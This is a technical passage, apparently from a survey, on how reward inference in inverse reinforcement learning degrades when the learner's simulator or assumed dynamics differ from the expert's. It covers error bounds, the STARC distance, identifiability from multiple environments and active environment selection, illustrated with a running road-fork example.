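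No example with d = 0.1 can do worse. This follows from an exact form of the simulation lemma, which Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr proved in 2024 and which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. Write h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, and δ for d/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's return can differ between the two sets of dynamics by at most

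B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

This figure doubles if rewards range from −1 to 1. For a very small mismatch, 2B is almost the same as Viano and colleagues' bound, so in that limit their bound is tight and the squared horizon is unavoidable. For larger mismatches, their bound overestimates the loss. The loss is still severe, at 166 out of a possible 200 for a simulator that is wrong 5% of the time.

These results assume an expert who always takes the best action. For a soft-optimal expert, the bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of d and the cube of the horizon. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, that term alone is about 780, even though no gap can exceed 20. The proof is loose, so this figure is no reason to expect large losses.

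Viano and colleagues also consider reward transfer. Suppose a learner infers the reward using the expert's exact dynamics, then trains a soft-optimal policy with it in its own environment. Their bound on the loss is

2 |R|max (γd + κ√d / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)²

where κ increases with the size of the inferred reward. Even a perfect simulator of the expert's world therefore gives a weak guarantee once the reward has to work elsewhere. The square root makes matters worse, since halving that term requires cutting the mismatch to a quarter.

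The proposed remedy is a robust learner, which trains against an opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The upper bound on this learner's loss is larger than the ordinary learner's by 2(1 − α)|R|max/(1 − γ)², but its actual loss need not be larger. In the example where the good action can fail once, the robust learner loses nothing if the opponent takes over exactly as often as the expert's action fails, because the opponent's moves account for the failures and the learner's own policy never needs to choose the bad state.

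### Why a small mismatch does not guarantee a small error in the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study error in the reward itself. They define a behavioural model as a rule that turns a reward into a policy, such as soft-optimality under given transition probabilities. The expert follows one behavioural model, while the learner assumes another and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under that model. The learner's model is ε-robust if it can explain any policy the expert might follow and every reward the learner could infer lies within a distance ε of the true one. The same bound must hold when the learner's assumptions are correct.

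This definition depends on how distance is measured. Subtracting one table of rewards from another works badly, because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while two tiny rewards, r and −r, are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use the STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance, which is defined relative to particular transition probabilities and a discount factor.

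The STARC distance between two reward functions is half the Euclidean distance between their standardized forms. Standardizing a reward function means finding the one with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that differ from it only by potential shaping or redistribution, then dividing it by that length. Redistribution changes the reward for an action at each possible next state but keeps the action's average reward the same.

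A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits the return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. A constant reward, which ranks all policies equally, is 0.5 away from every reward that ranks some policies above others. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but under their definition orthogonal standardised rewards are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

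If the learner has the right dynamics and knows the soft-optimal policy exactly, it achieves a distance of 0. The rewards that fit the policy differ only by shaping and redistribution, so they rank policies identically in that environment. If the expert instead always takes the best action, the learner cannot achieve a small ε even with a perfect simulator, because two rewards can have the same best policy but rank other policies differently.

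The guarantee fails for both kinds of expert when the dynamics are wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's transition probabilities differ at all from the expert's, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds whichever transition probabilities define the distance. Their earlier work classed two rewards only as equivalent or not, so it could not distinguish slight errors from serious ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents both approaches.

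The fork illustrates the construction behind this theorem. If the reward depends on where a road leads, it can include a term for the short road that equals 1 for reaching the goal and −19 for ending in the ditch. In the simulator, this term averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, so it has no effect on simulated choices. In reality, it averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 19 = −3. The learner could add or subtract ten times this term and fit the driver's choices equally well. In the real world, adding that multiple lowers the short road's value by 30, and subtracting it raises the value by 30. Both changes are much larger than the penalty of 1.35 from the earlier calculation.

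A better simulator does not remove the problem. If its probability of reaching the goal were 0.81 instead of 0.95, a term paying 1 at the goal and about −4.26 in the ditch would average zero in the simulator and −0.053 in reality. Multiplying that term by a thousand would still change the real value of the short road by about 53. A smaller mismatch just requires a larger multiple to produce the same error.

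The figure of 0.5 also follows from this. Suppose one reward adds a huge multiple of the term and another subtracts it. The two rank real policies in nearly opposite orders, so they are almost 1 apart, and at least one of them must be nearly 0.5 or more from the true reward.

Many IRL methods learn a reward r(s, a) that doesn't depend on the next state, so there is nothing to redistribute. Potential shaping can have the same effect as redistribution, because demonstrations alone don't limit W, the learner's error about the value of each state. If the learner knows the state values, the remaining artefact shrinks with the mismatch. The results on sets of rewards therefore guarantee that some reward that fits the demonstrations is close to the true one, but the learner can't identify it from the demonstrations.

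Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards a learner may consider could avoid some of these failures, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward. The original fork example did this by fixing the values of the goal and the ditch, which ruled out an extra reward at either. The theorem also describes a worst case, in which one bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. A learner that sensibly prefers simple rewards might do well with most experts, and Skalse and Abate discuss a probabilistic definition that would allow for this.

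A wrong temperature does no harm by this measure because it only rescales the inferred reward, but a wrong discount factor is as bad as wrong dynamics whenever actions have any effect on what happens next.

The choice of distance also accounts for some of the pessimism. Suppose one driver values the short road 0.001 more than the long one, and another values it 0.001 less. The first takes the short road on 50.025% of trips and the second on 49.975%, so an observer would need millions of trips to tell them apart. Yet the STARC distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. A planner that made such an error when choosing between two almost equally good roads would lose almost no reward.

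### A bound that shrinks with the mismatch

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. Their learner chooses the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under its model of the demonstrator. To measure the error in that model, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each of the expert's actions, this takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under the expert's policy and the probability under the learner's model, both with the true θ, and averages the result over the expert's behaviour. Their bound is

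expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

The bound assumes that the demonstrations single out one value of θ, and that the expert's policy and the learner's model are both strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

With plentiful data, the learner's model fits the demonstrations worse at the true θ than at the inferred θ, but by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a point at distance x from the best fit must fit worse by at least cx²/2. So the squared distance between the true and inferred θ is at most twice the divergence divided by c.

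Hong and colleagues then treat an expert with false beliefs about the dynamics. They bound the KL divergence by

2 |A| Rmax Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, Rmax is the largest size of a reward and Δ is the largest L1 distance between the dynamics the expert believed in and those the learner assumes. Combined with the first bound, this makes the squared error in θ at most proportional to the mismatch. The mathematics is the same when the expert's beliefs are correct and the learner's simulator is wrong.

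At the fork, the bound on the squared error is much tighter than the bound on the KL divergence. Let θ be the reward for taking the short road, with possible values from −1.35 to 0. The true value is 0 and the learner infers −1.35, so the squared error is 1.82. The KL divergence is 0.22 and c is about 0.093, which gives a useful bound of 4.6 on the squared error. With rewards of up to 10 and a mismatch of 0.3, the bound on the divergence is 1,200, more than five thousand times the actual value.

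Much of the optimism comes from the assumptions. Potential shaping and redistribution change the reward without changing any choice probability, so the curvature in those directions is zero and no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate question, which excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate use to break the guarantee.

Strong log-concavity can also limit the number of reward parameters. With k actions, the choice probabilities at one state can determine at most k − 1 parameters. If the condition has to hold at every state, as Hong and colleagues state it, the whole reward function can have at most k − 1 parameters. The Pittsburgh taxi model had 22 weights and about three possible moves per road segment, so it would not meet the condition. The argument sketched above needs curvature only on average over the demonstrations, which is far easier to satisfy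 when they cover many different states. A full table of rewards would still fail, because shaping can change the rewards without changing the choice probabilities.

Hong and colleagues argue that the condition is natural, since raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. They also give a simple exception, a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best action only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. The probability of moving up therefore falls and then rises again as θ increases.

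Without log-concavity, the error can be large here too. Hong and colleagues prove that for any problem with continuous actions, any dataset and any model of the demonstrator, some true demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet produces a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This holds even though each recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take. The proof constructs the demonstrator by raising the probability of actions in tiny intervals around the recorded ones. Hong and colleagues consider this contrived, and they are probably right, since the demonstrator's habits would have to fit whichever actions the researchers happened to record.

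An agent can behave badly in a new environment even when the error in θ is small. Hong and colleagues say they do not bound performance because some environments have dynamics that amplify small disagreements between the inferred and true rewards. The amplification is limited if the inferred reward is within e of the true one for every state and action. An agent that optimises the inferred reward then loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in any environment, or 200e when γ = 0.99. But a small error in θ may not mean a small e because, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, a reward can change abruptly with its parameters.

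### Comparing the measures on one reward

The measures can give conflicting results even for a single inferred reward. The table shows their values for the fork, using the real road conditions and the learner's penalty of 1.35.

| Measure of error | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Return lost by taking the road that the inferred reward ranks first | 0 | 1 |
| STARC distance from the true reward | 0 | 1 |
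| Error in the reward for taking the short road | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Before the repair, the short road is worth 5.85 in reality under the inferred reward, and the long road is worth 8. This exaggerates the driver's real preference for the long road but does not change the ranking. After the repair, the inferred reward still ranks the long road first, so the planner loses 1. With only two roads to rank, the STARC distance must be 0 or 1. The parameter error stays the same throughout because it does not depend on the state of the road.

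For imitation, the relevant result is the performance bound. It holds however wrong the reward is, provided the learner can match the expert's visits, and it is worth calculating when the horizon is short. Researchers cannot rely on it if they want to read the reward as a description of the driver or transfer it to a repaired road. Skalse and Abate prove that an accurate simulator is not sufficient for these purposes. Hong and colleagues prove that it can be, but only after the researcher removes the ambiguity, for example by using a few parameters whose effects can be told apart in the demonstrations. That restriction has to come from knowledge about the expert, and Hong and colleagues' bound applies only if the restriction is correct.

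### Exploiting an imperfect world model

Related theory describes what goes wrong when an agent optimises a known reward in an inaccurate model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two sets of dynamics as exploitable if, under the same reward, some policy is better than another in one and worse in the other. The fork's simulator and the real road meet this definition because, under the driver's true reward, the long road is better by 0.8 in reality but the short road is better by 0.55 in the simulator.

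The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, two sets of dynamics are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because these sets also meet the condition.

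The proof uses the direction in which a small policy change raises the return fastest. If this direction differs between the real dynamics and the model, some small change raises the return in one and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the change rank in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere, all policies must rank in the same order under both.

Two different rankings disagree about some pair of policies by definition. The theorem adds only that at least one pair must be reversed, rather than merely tied under one set of dynamics and separated under the other. It does not show that any reversal is large. With a finite list of policies, reversals are sometimes avoidable, but the paper leaves open which conditions guarantee this.

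The paper also converts exploitation of errors in the dynamics into reward hacking, in which an agent does well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. If policy π has a higher return than π′ under the real dynamics but a lower return under the model, the proxy reward is defined as the occupancy measure of π′ minus that of π, both taken in the real environment without the factor (1 − γ). In that environment, the return of π′ under the proxy exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between the two measures, while π still has the higher return under the original reward.

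The reverse conversion can fail. If the reward depends only on the action taken, and two policies each always take one fixed action, no change to the dynamics can alter their order, though a change to the reward can. The original conversion also does not show what IRL would infer, because it builds a reward from two chosen policies to prove that a conflict exists, whereas an IRL algorithm has to fit the expert's behaviour.

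More practical is the paper's safe horizon. It allows small reversals and rules out any in which each set of dynamics favours its own choice by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this is certain as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

H = (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

The formula follows from the exact simulation lemma. A reversal larger than ε in both directions would require at least one policy's return to differ by more than ε between the two sets of dynamics, and the lemma rules this out when B is at most ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is about 5.5 steps (γ = 0.82). Extending it to 100 steps with the same tolerance requires a δ of about 0.0001, which means the simulator can misplace at most one ten-thousandth of the probability for any state and action. The limit is exact, since the paper constructs two-state examples that exceed the tolerance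 at any longer horizon.

These results apply directly to optimising a reward in a simulator after inference. They bear on inference itself only because an IRL algorithm repeatedly performs the same optimisation. None of them bounds how far an inferred reward can be from the true one. At the fork, the inferred penalty of 1.35 cancels the simulator's optimism, so simulated behaviour no longer shows the exploitation.

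The penalty protects a planner who keeps using the same simulator. But if an engineer later corrects the simulator and keeps the inferred reward, the prediction gets worse. Correcting the probability to 0.8 lowers the short road's value from 7.2 to 5.85, and the predicted share of trips on it falls from the correct 31% to about 10%.

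## Demonstrations under several dynamics

Most rewards that predict the same behaviour under one set of transition dynamics predict different behaviour under another, so observing the expert in a second environment can rule many of them out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed this approach in 2016 and distinguished ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of a reward when the expert always acts optimally, from ambiguity that the right choice of environments can remove.

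### The same driver before and after a repair

Two quantities determine the driver's choice at the fork. Let x be the reward for taking the short road minus the reward for taking the long one, and let D be the value of the goal minus the value of the ditch. The true values are x = 1, because the long road carries a penalty of 1, and D = 10. If the short road reaches the goal with probability p, its total value exceeds the long road's by

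x − 0.9 (1 − p) D

For a soft-optimal driver, this is also the log-odds of taking the short road, so the recorded choices reveal it. Before the repair, p is 0.8 and the driver takes the short road 31% of the time, which gives x − 0.18 D = −0.8. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do x = −0.8 and D = 0, which describe a driver who dislikes the short road and doesn't mind the ditch.

After the repair, p is 1 and D drops out. The driver now takes the short road 73% of the time, so x = 1. The earlier equation then gives D = 10, so the learner doesn't need to be given the value of the goal or the ditch.

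Some environments are more useful than others for learning a reward from demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where demonstrations in the first yield a reward that works in both. Demonstrations in the second leave the reward ambiguous however much feedback the learner receives, and this ambiguity can cause failures in the first.

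### When two environments are enough

In a larger problem, the changes that one environment cannot reveal are potential shaping under its dynamics. A change stays hidden in two environments if it is shaping in both, possibly with different potentials. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the identifiability condition of Cao and colleagues in these terms. They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

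w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Two soft-optimal experts with the same reward then determine that reward up to an added constant. With n states and k actions there are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition is easy to meet when actions have varied effects.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test a computer can run. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments and I is the identity matrix. They then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. In a grid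 of 100 cells, a move went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. This pair of environments passed the test, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently.

No number of experts can identify a reward for something that changes independently of what anyone does, such as the weather. A driver may love sunny days, but the choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so this preference never affects the choice. For the same reason, the learner can often plan well without knowing this reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, under which every reward that fits the observed experts also leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. In a windy grid with 400 states, observing four experts under different wind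 distributions was enough to plan for new distributions, although the reward remained unidentifiable.

Restricting the form of the reward can also help recover it. In a model of a firm's investment with productivity shocks outside its control, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, they could recover it exactly.

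### How different the environments must be

These conditions assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Suppose the council improves the short road only slightly, raising p from 0.8 to 0.81. The driver's log-odds rise by 0.09, and the learner estimates D by dividing this change by 0.9 × 0.01. With 4,000 recorded trips before the improvement and 4,000 after it, the sampling error in the change is about 0.05, so the estimate of D is typically off by about 5. With a full repair and the same number of trips, it is off by about 0.3. Both pairs of environments identify the reward in principle, but the estimate from the slight improvement is too noisy to be of much practical use.

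*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme example. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In one environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. Because the agent has almost no influence on the next state, it acts almost at random, and the opposite reward explains its behaviour nearly as well as the true one. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

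A learner that settled on the opposite reward would do badly in a third environment, where one action keeps the agent in the bad state and every other action leads to the good one. It would lose about 4.8, or nearly five steps' worth of reward. (The printed formula puts the special action in the good state, but the published loss comes out only if that action is in the bad state.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, and principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces point. The smallest angle is always zero because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. The next one, θ₂, measures how well the pair of environments separates everything else. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, using it in any other environment loses at most

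ε / (c sin²(θ₂/2))

where c depends on the problem. Shrinking the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses, because 1/c can be enormous. With the usual entropy bonus, four actions and an effective horizon of 10 steps, it contains a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million.

A test of this idea used a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. With stronger winds, the two environments differed more, and the reward inferred from both experts' demonstrations was closer to the true one and worked better under a south wind.

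They also prove that a reward inferred from one expert transfers to sufficiently similar dynamics, with a loss that depends on the largest principal angle. A reward inferred from real demonstrations should therefore work well in a simulator that closely matches the real world. Demonstrations from that simulator would add little to the real ones, however, because nearly the same changes to the reward are undetectable in both settings.

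### Letting the learner choose the environment

If demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner picks an environment from a set before each demonstration. It keeps a probability distribution over rewards and uses it to find, for each environment, the policy with the smallest expected loss compared with acting optimally under the true reward. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where this smallest expected loss is largest.

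Suppose the learner has watched the driver before the repair and gives equal probability to the true reward and to the alternative with x = −0.8 and D = 0. Both rewards favour the long road by 0.8 at the unrepaired fork, so another visit there has an expected loss of zero. On the repaired road, the true reward favours the short road by 1 and the alternative favours the long road by 0.8. The learner's best choice is the short road, with an expected loss of 0.4, so it asks to see the driver after the repair.

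In a maze with three goals and patches of lava, this method found all the goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. An expert in a fixed maze visited only the nearest goal, and three randomly generated mazes were also not enough to reveal all three goals.

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and extracts a reward from the classifier. In their version, all environments share one state-only reward, but each has its own shaping term, which can account for ambiguity specific to that environment. The table shows how well policies trained on the inferred rewards performed in environments where the learner had never seen the expert. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. Each method had 50 demonstrations.

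| Source of demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by the learner | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| One environment, copying actions without a reward | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots, choosing environments at random worked about as well as choosing them deliberately, so most of the benefit came from having several environments. Choosing deliberately clearly helped in the maze and on Swimmer. But on Swimmer, copying the expert's actions worked better than any inferred reward, apparently because the same movements succeed under all the variations.

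### Choosing by information gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues give no guarantee on how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin and colleagues give one for a related method. In each of n rounds, their learner chooses an environment from a finite set and receives m demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert. The reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights θ, and the learner aims for a small loss in the environment where the inferred reward does worst.

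The method first determines what demonstrations in each environment can reveal about the reward weights θ. Let V(θ) be the highest return available in an environment, including the entropy bonus, when the weights are θ. The curvature of V in a given direction measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to a change of θ in that direction. Where the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations in that environment will provide information about θ in that direction. The remaining directions form the environment's identifiable subspace. At the unrepaired fork, each trip supplies a curvature of 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, for the combination x − 0.18 D, and none for changes to x and D that leave this combination the same. The repaired road supplies information about x alone, so the two environments together identify both x and D.

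After each round, the learner fits θ to all the demonstrations so far by maximum likelihood. It removes the part of each environment's data that falls outside that environment's identifiable subspace, so that sampling noise cannot move the estimate in directions the data do not constrain.

The learner begins with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, because curvature depends on θ and an early estimate of θ may be misleading about which environments are informative. The warm-up ends when the learner has enough information in every identifiable direction. Its length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the rounds in their experiments.

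From then on, the learner calculates an information gain for each environment P:

g(P) = max over v of (curvature of P along v) / (total curvature so far along v)

where v ranges over the identifiable directions. The gain is large if P is informative about something that earlier demonstrations barely covered. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the current reward in P is at most g(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environment with the largest gain is therefore also the one with the weakest guarantee, and the learner sends the expert there next. The experiments used a variant of this score that counts all directions instead of only the largest ratio.

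With high probability, the loss in every environment in the set is then at most of order

d* d / (n m)

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of identifiable dimensions across all the environments, and d* is a similar quantity that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The result requires that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and that m is not too large. The loss shrinks as 1/n, even though the error in θ shrinks only as 1/√n, because a small error in θ causes a loss proportional to its square. Villin and colleagues build here on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which covers fixed dynamics.

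For an environment outside the set, the loss has an extra bias term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term depends on how much the expert's behaviour in that environment responds to directions that no environment in the set covers.

### How much the active method saved

Villin and colleagues tested the method with computed experts whose rewards they knew. The method saved the most demonstrations on a set of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

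They also built sets of ten artificial environments with 20 states and five actions each, controlling the principal angles between them. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference. The next table shows the loss, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some environments were near-duplicates and others were distinct from the rest.

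| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing the environments deliberately mattered mainly when some of them were redundant. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, so inferring a reward did not help with transfer when the demonstrations left too much of the reward undetermined.

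The guarantee covers the version with a warm-up, but the version without one performed better in the experiments. The theory also predicts an advantage over taking turns only when there are more environments than identifiable dimensions. The mazes had 245 reward parameters and 100 environments, so the theorem probably does not explain the fivefold saving.

The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, which is another reason for caution. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, which reveals that all the squares within reach are equally rewarding. Unsolvable mazes therefore provide some information when the expert is computed, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had assumed they provide none. But a person stuck in a maze might stop, search systematically or complain, and the learner would wrongly infer a preference from any of these.

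### Combining real and simulated demonstrations

An engineer can change a simulator's friction or road layout in minutes and can, at least in principle, know its transition probabilities exactly, because someone programmed them. These features make a simulator seem convenient as a second environment, but the guarantees above rest on two assumptions that a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations may violate.

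These methods assume that the learner knows the dynamics of every environment in which the expert acts. Cao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm runs rollouts in each expert's environment, and Villin and colleagues use each environment's transition probabilities to calculate its curvature. But the learner has only an estimate of the real environment's dynamics.

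Suppose the driver's real trips come from the unrepaired road, the simulated trips come from a perfect simulation of the repaired road, and the learner believes the real road succeeds with probability 0.95 when the true probability is 0.8. The simulated trips give x = 1, which is correct. The real trips then imply D = 40, as in the earlier example with a known penalty. The learner now has a unique answer that is four times too large, whereas with one environment it could at least have known that D was undetermined. A third environment might expose the error, as the third road did in the earlier example.

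How much the error distorts the inferred reward depends on its size relative to the difference between the environments. When the simulated road succeeds with probability 0.81, a learner that wrongly believes the real road succeeds with probability 0.79 infers D = 5. When the simulated road always succeeds, the same mistake leads it to infer D = 9.5. Simulated demonstrations are therefore most useful when the simulator differs from the real world by much more than the uncertainty about the real world, although simulators are usually built to resemble it closely.

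Rolland and colleagues provide a test for estimated dynamics. Let ε bound the error in each action's transition matrix, measured by the spectral norm, and let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix built from the estimates. The true environments identify the reward up to a constant if

σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂)

With four actions and γ = 0.9, σ must exceed about 2.5ε. Passing this test shows that the real environments contain enough information, but a learner using the wrong matrices may still infer the wrong reward. A standard argument about linear equations bounds part of the error. If the learner knows both policies exactly and solves for the state values by least squares, then, ignoring constants, the relative error in those values is at most the test's threshold divided by σ, so passing by a factor of ten limits it to 10%. The inferred reward also contains the direct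 artefact from using the wrong probabilities in the final step.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which demonstrations come from one environment and the policy has to work in another. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then plans with it. The paper's method solves the equations for both environments together, which removes the leading effect of errors in solving those for the demonstration environment. A simulation of sepsis treatment supported the theory. Solving the equations together should make transfer less sensitive to small estimation errors, but it does not supply information that the demonstrations lack.

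The guarantees also assume that the expert pursues the same reward everywhere. Villin and colleagues show that if the expert is slightly mistaken about the task, or more random than the learner assumes, this adds a loss that further demonstrations cannot remove. Their analysis requires the mistake to be the same in every environment, so it would not cover a driver who cares less about time or fuel in a simulator than on a real road.

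Suppose the long road's penalty at the fork feels like 0.5 in the simulator instead of 1. The simulated trips on the repaired road then give x = 0.5. Even if the learner knows the real road's dynamics perfectly, combining this with the real trips gives D = 1.3 / 0.18, or about 7.2, which understates how much the driver minds the ditch. A team could avoid estimating the real dynamics by collecting all its demonstrations in several simulated environments. It would then rely entirely on the assumptions that people want the same things in a simulator as in the world and have practised enough to know how each simulated environment behaves.

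## Experiments with deliberately wrong simulators

Depending on their assumptions, the theorems allow errors in the reward that range from small to unlimited. Experiments can show where particular cases fall in that range. A human expert's true reward is unknown, so researchers choose a reward themselves, compute an expert policy for it under one set of transition dynamics, and record demonstrations. The learner receives the demonstrations without the reward and infers a reward under different dynamics. The researchers can increase the mismatch between the two sets of dynamics step by step and measure how much worse the result gets.

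The most direct way to score the result is to compare the inferred reward with the planted one. Researchers can also train a policy on the inferred reward and measure how much of the planted reward it earns, or check how well that policy predicts the expert's choices. These methods can give conflicting results. At the fork, the learner with the optimistic simulator would have scored perfectly on choices made inside the simulator, despite inferring a penalty of 1.35 that the driver did not feel.

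Herman and colleagues, Viano and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Kang, Liu and colleagues (*Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*, 2021) all ran experiments with planted rewards. Only Hong's team measured the error in the inferred reward itself.

| Study | Source of the mismatch | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | The learner estimates the dynamics from a few demonstrations | Probability of the true expert's behaviour under the learned model |
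| Viano and colleagues | Expert and learner face different amounts of random movement | Planted reward earned in the learner's environment |
| Kang and colleagues | The simulator has a longer wall or a robot with disabled joints | Planted reward earned in the simulator |
| Hong and colleagues | The expert has false beliefs about the dynamics | Squared error in one reward parameter |

### Estimating the dynamics along with the reward

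Herman and colleagues give their learner no simulator at all. It has to build one from the demonstrations, and it does so while inferring the reward, by maximising

L = Σ ( log π(aₜ | sₜ) + log P̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) )

where the sum runs over every recorded step. The first term measures how well the current reward and dynamics explain the expert's choices, and the second how well the dynamics explain what happened next. A more usual procedure fits P̂ to the recorded outcomes, freezes it, and then fits the reward to the choices. Adjusting both together lets the choices correct the dynamics as well.

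In the fork example, suppose the learner knows the driver's rewards and has 100 recorded trips, 31 of them on the short road. The outcomes of those 31 trips give the road's success probability with a standard error of about 0.07. The driver's choices give a more precise estimate. Raising the success probability by 0.01 raises the log-odds of taking the short road by 0.09, so the split between the roads gives the probability with a standard error of about 0.024. But if the driver's liking for the short road is also unknown, the choices determine only a combination of that liking and the success probability. The learner must then estimate the probability from the 31 outcomes alone, and their sampling error leads to an error of about 0.65 in the inferred liking.

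To maximise L, the learner has to know how a small change in any parameter alters the expert's choices. Writing ∂ for the effect of such a change,

∂Q(s, a) = ∂r(s, a) + γ Σ ∂P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) E ∂Q(s′, a′)

where the sums run over next states and E averages over the policy's next action. A change in a transition probability therefore matters in proportion to the value of the state it leads to, and its effect carries back to earlier states. Herman's team proves that applying this equation repeatedly converges to a single answer. The algorithm starts from a transition model fitted to the recorded outcomes, solves for Q, moves the reward weights and transition probabilities a small step uphill, and repeats.

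In the experiments, the expert's beliefs about the dynamics were correct, so choices and outcomes both supplied evidence about one transition model.

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task. They divided a satellite photograph into cells of forest and open ground. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was, and staying always succeeded. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and slipped to the left or right with probability 0.1 each. In the forest, a move succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise left the agent at random in another neighbouring cell or its current one. The expert therefore had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer, more reliable routes over open ground. The planted reward had two parts, each with a weight of 6. One was for the brightness of the cell in the photograph, which favoured roads, and the other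 was for reaching the goal.

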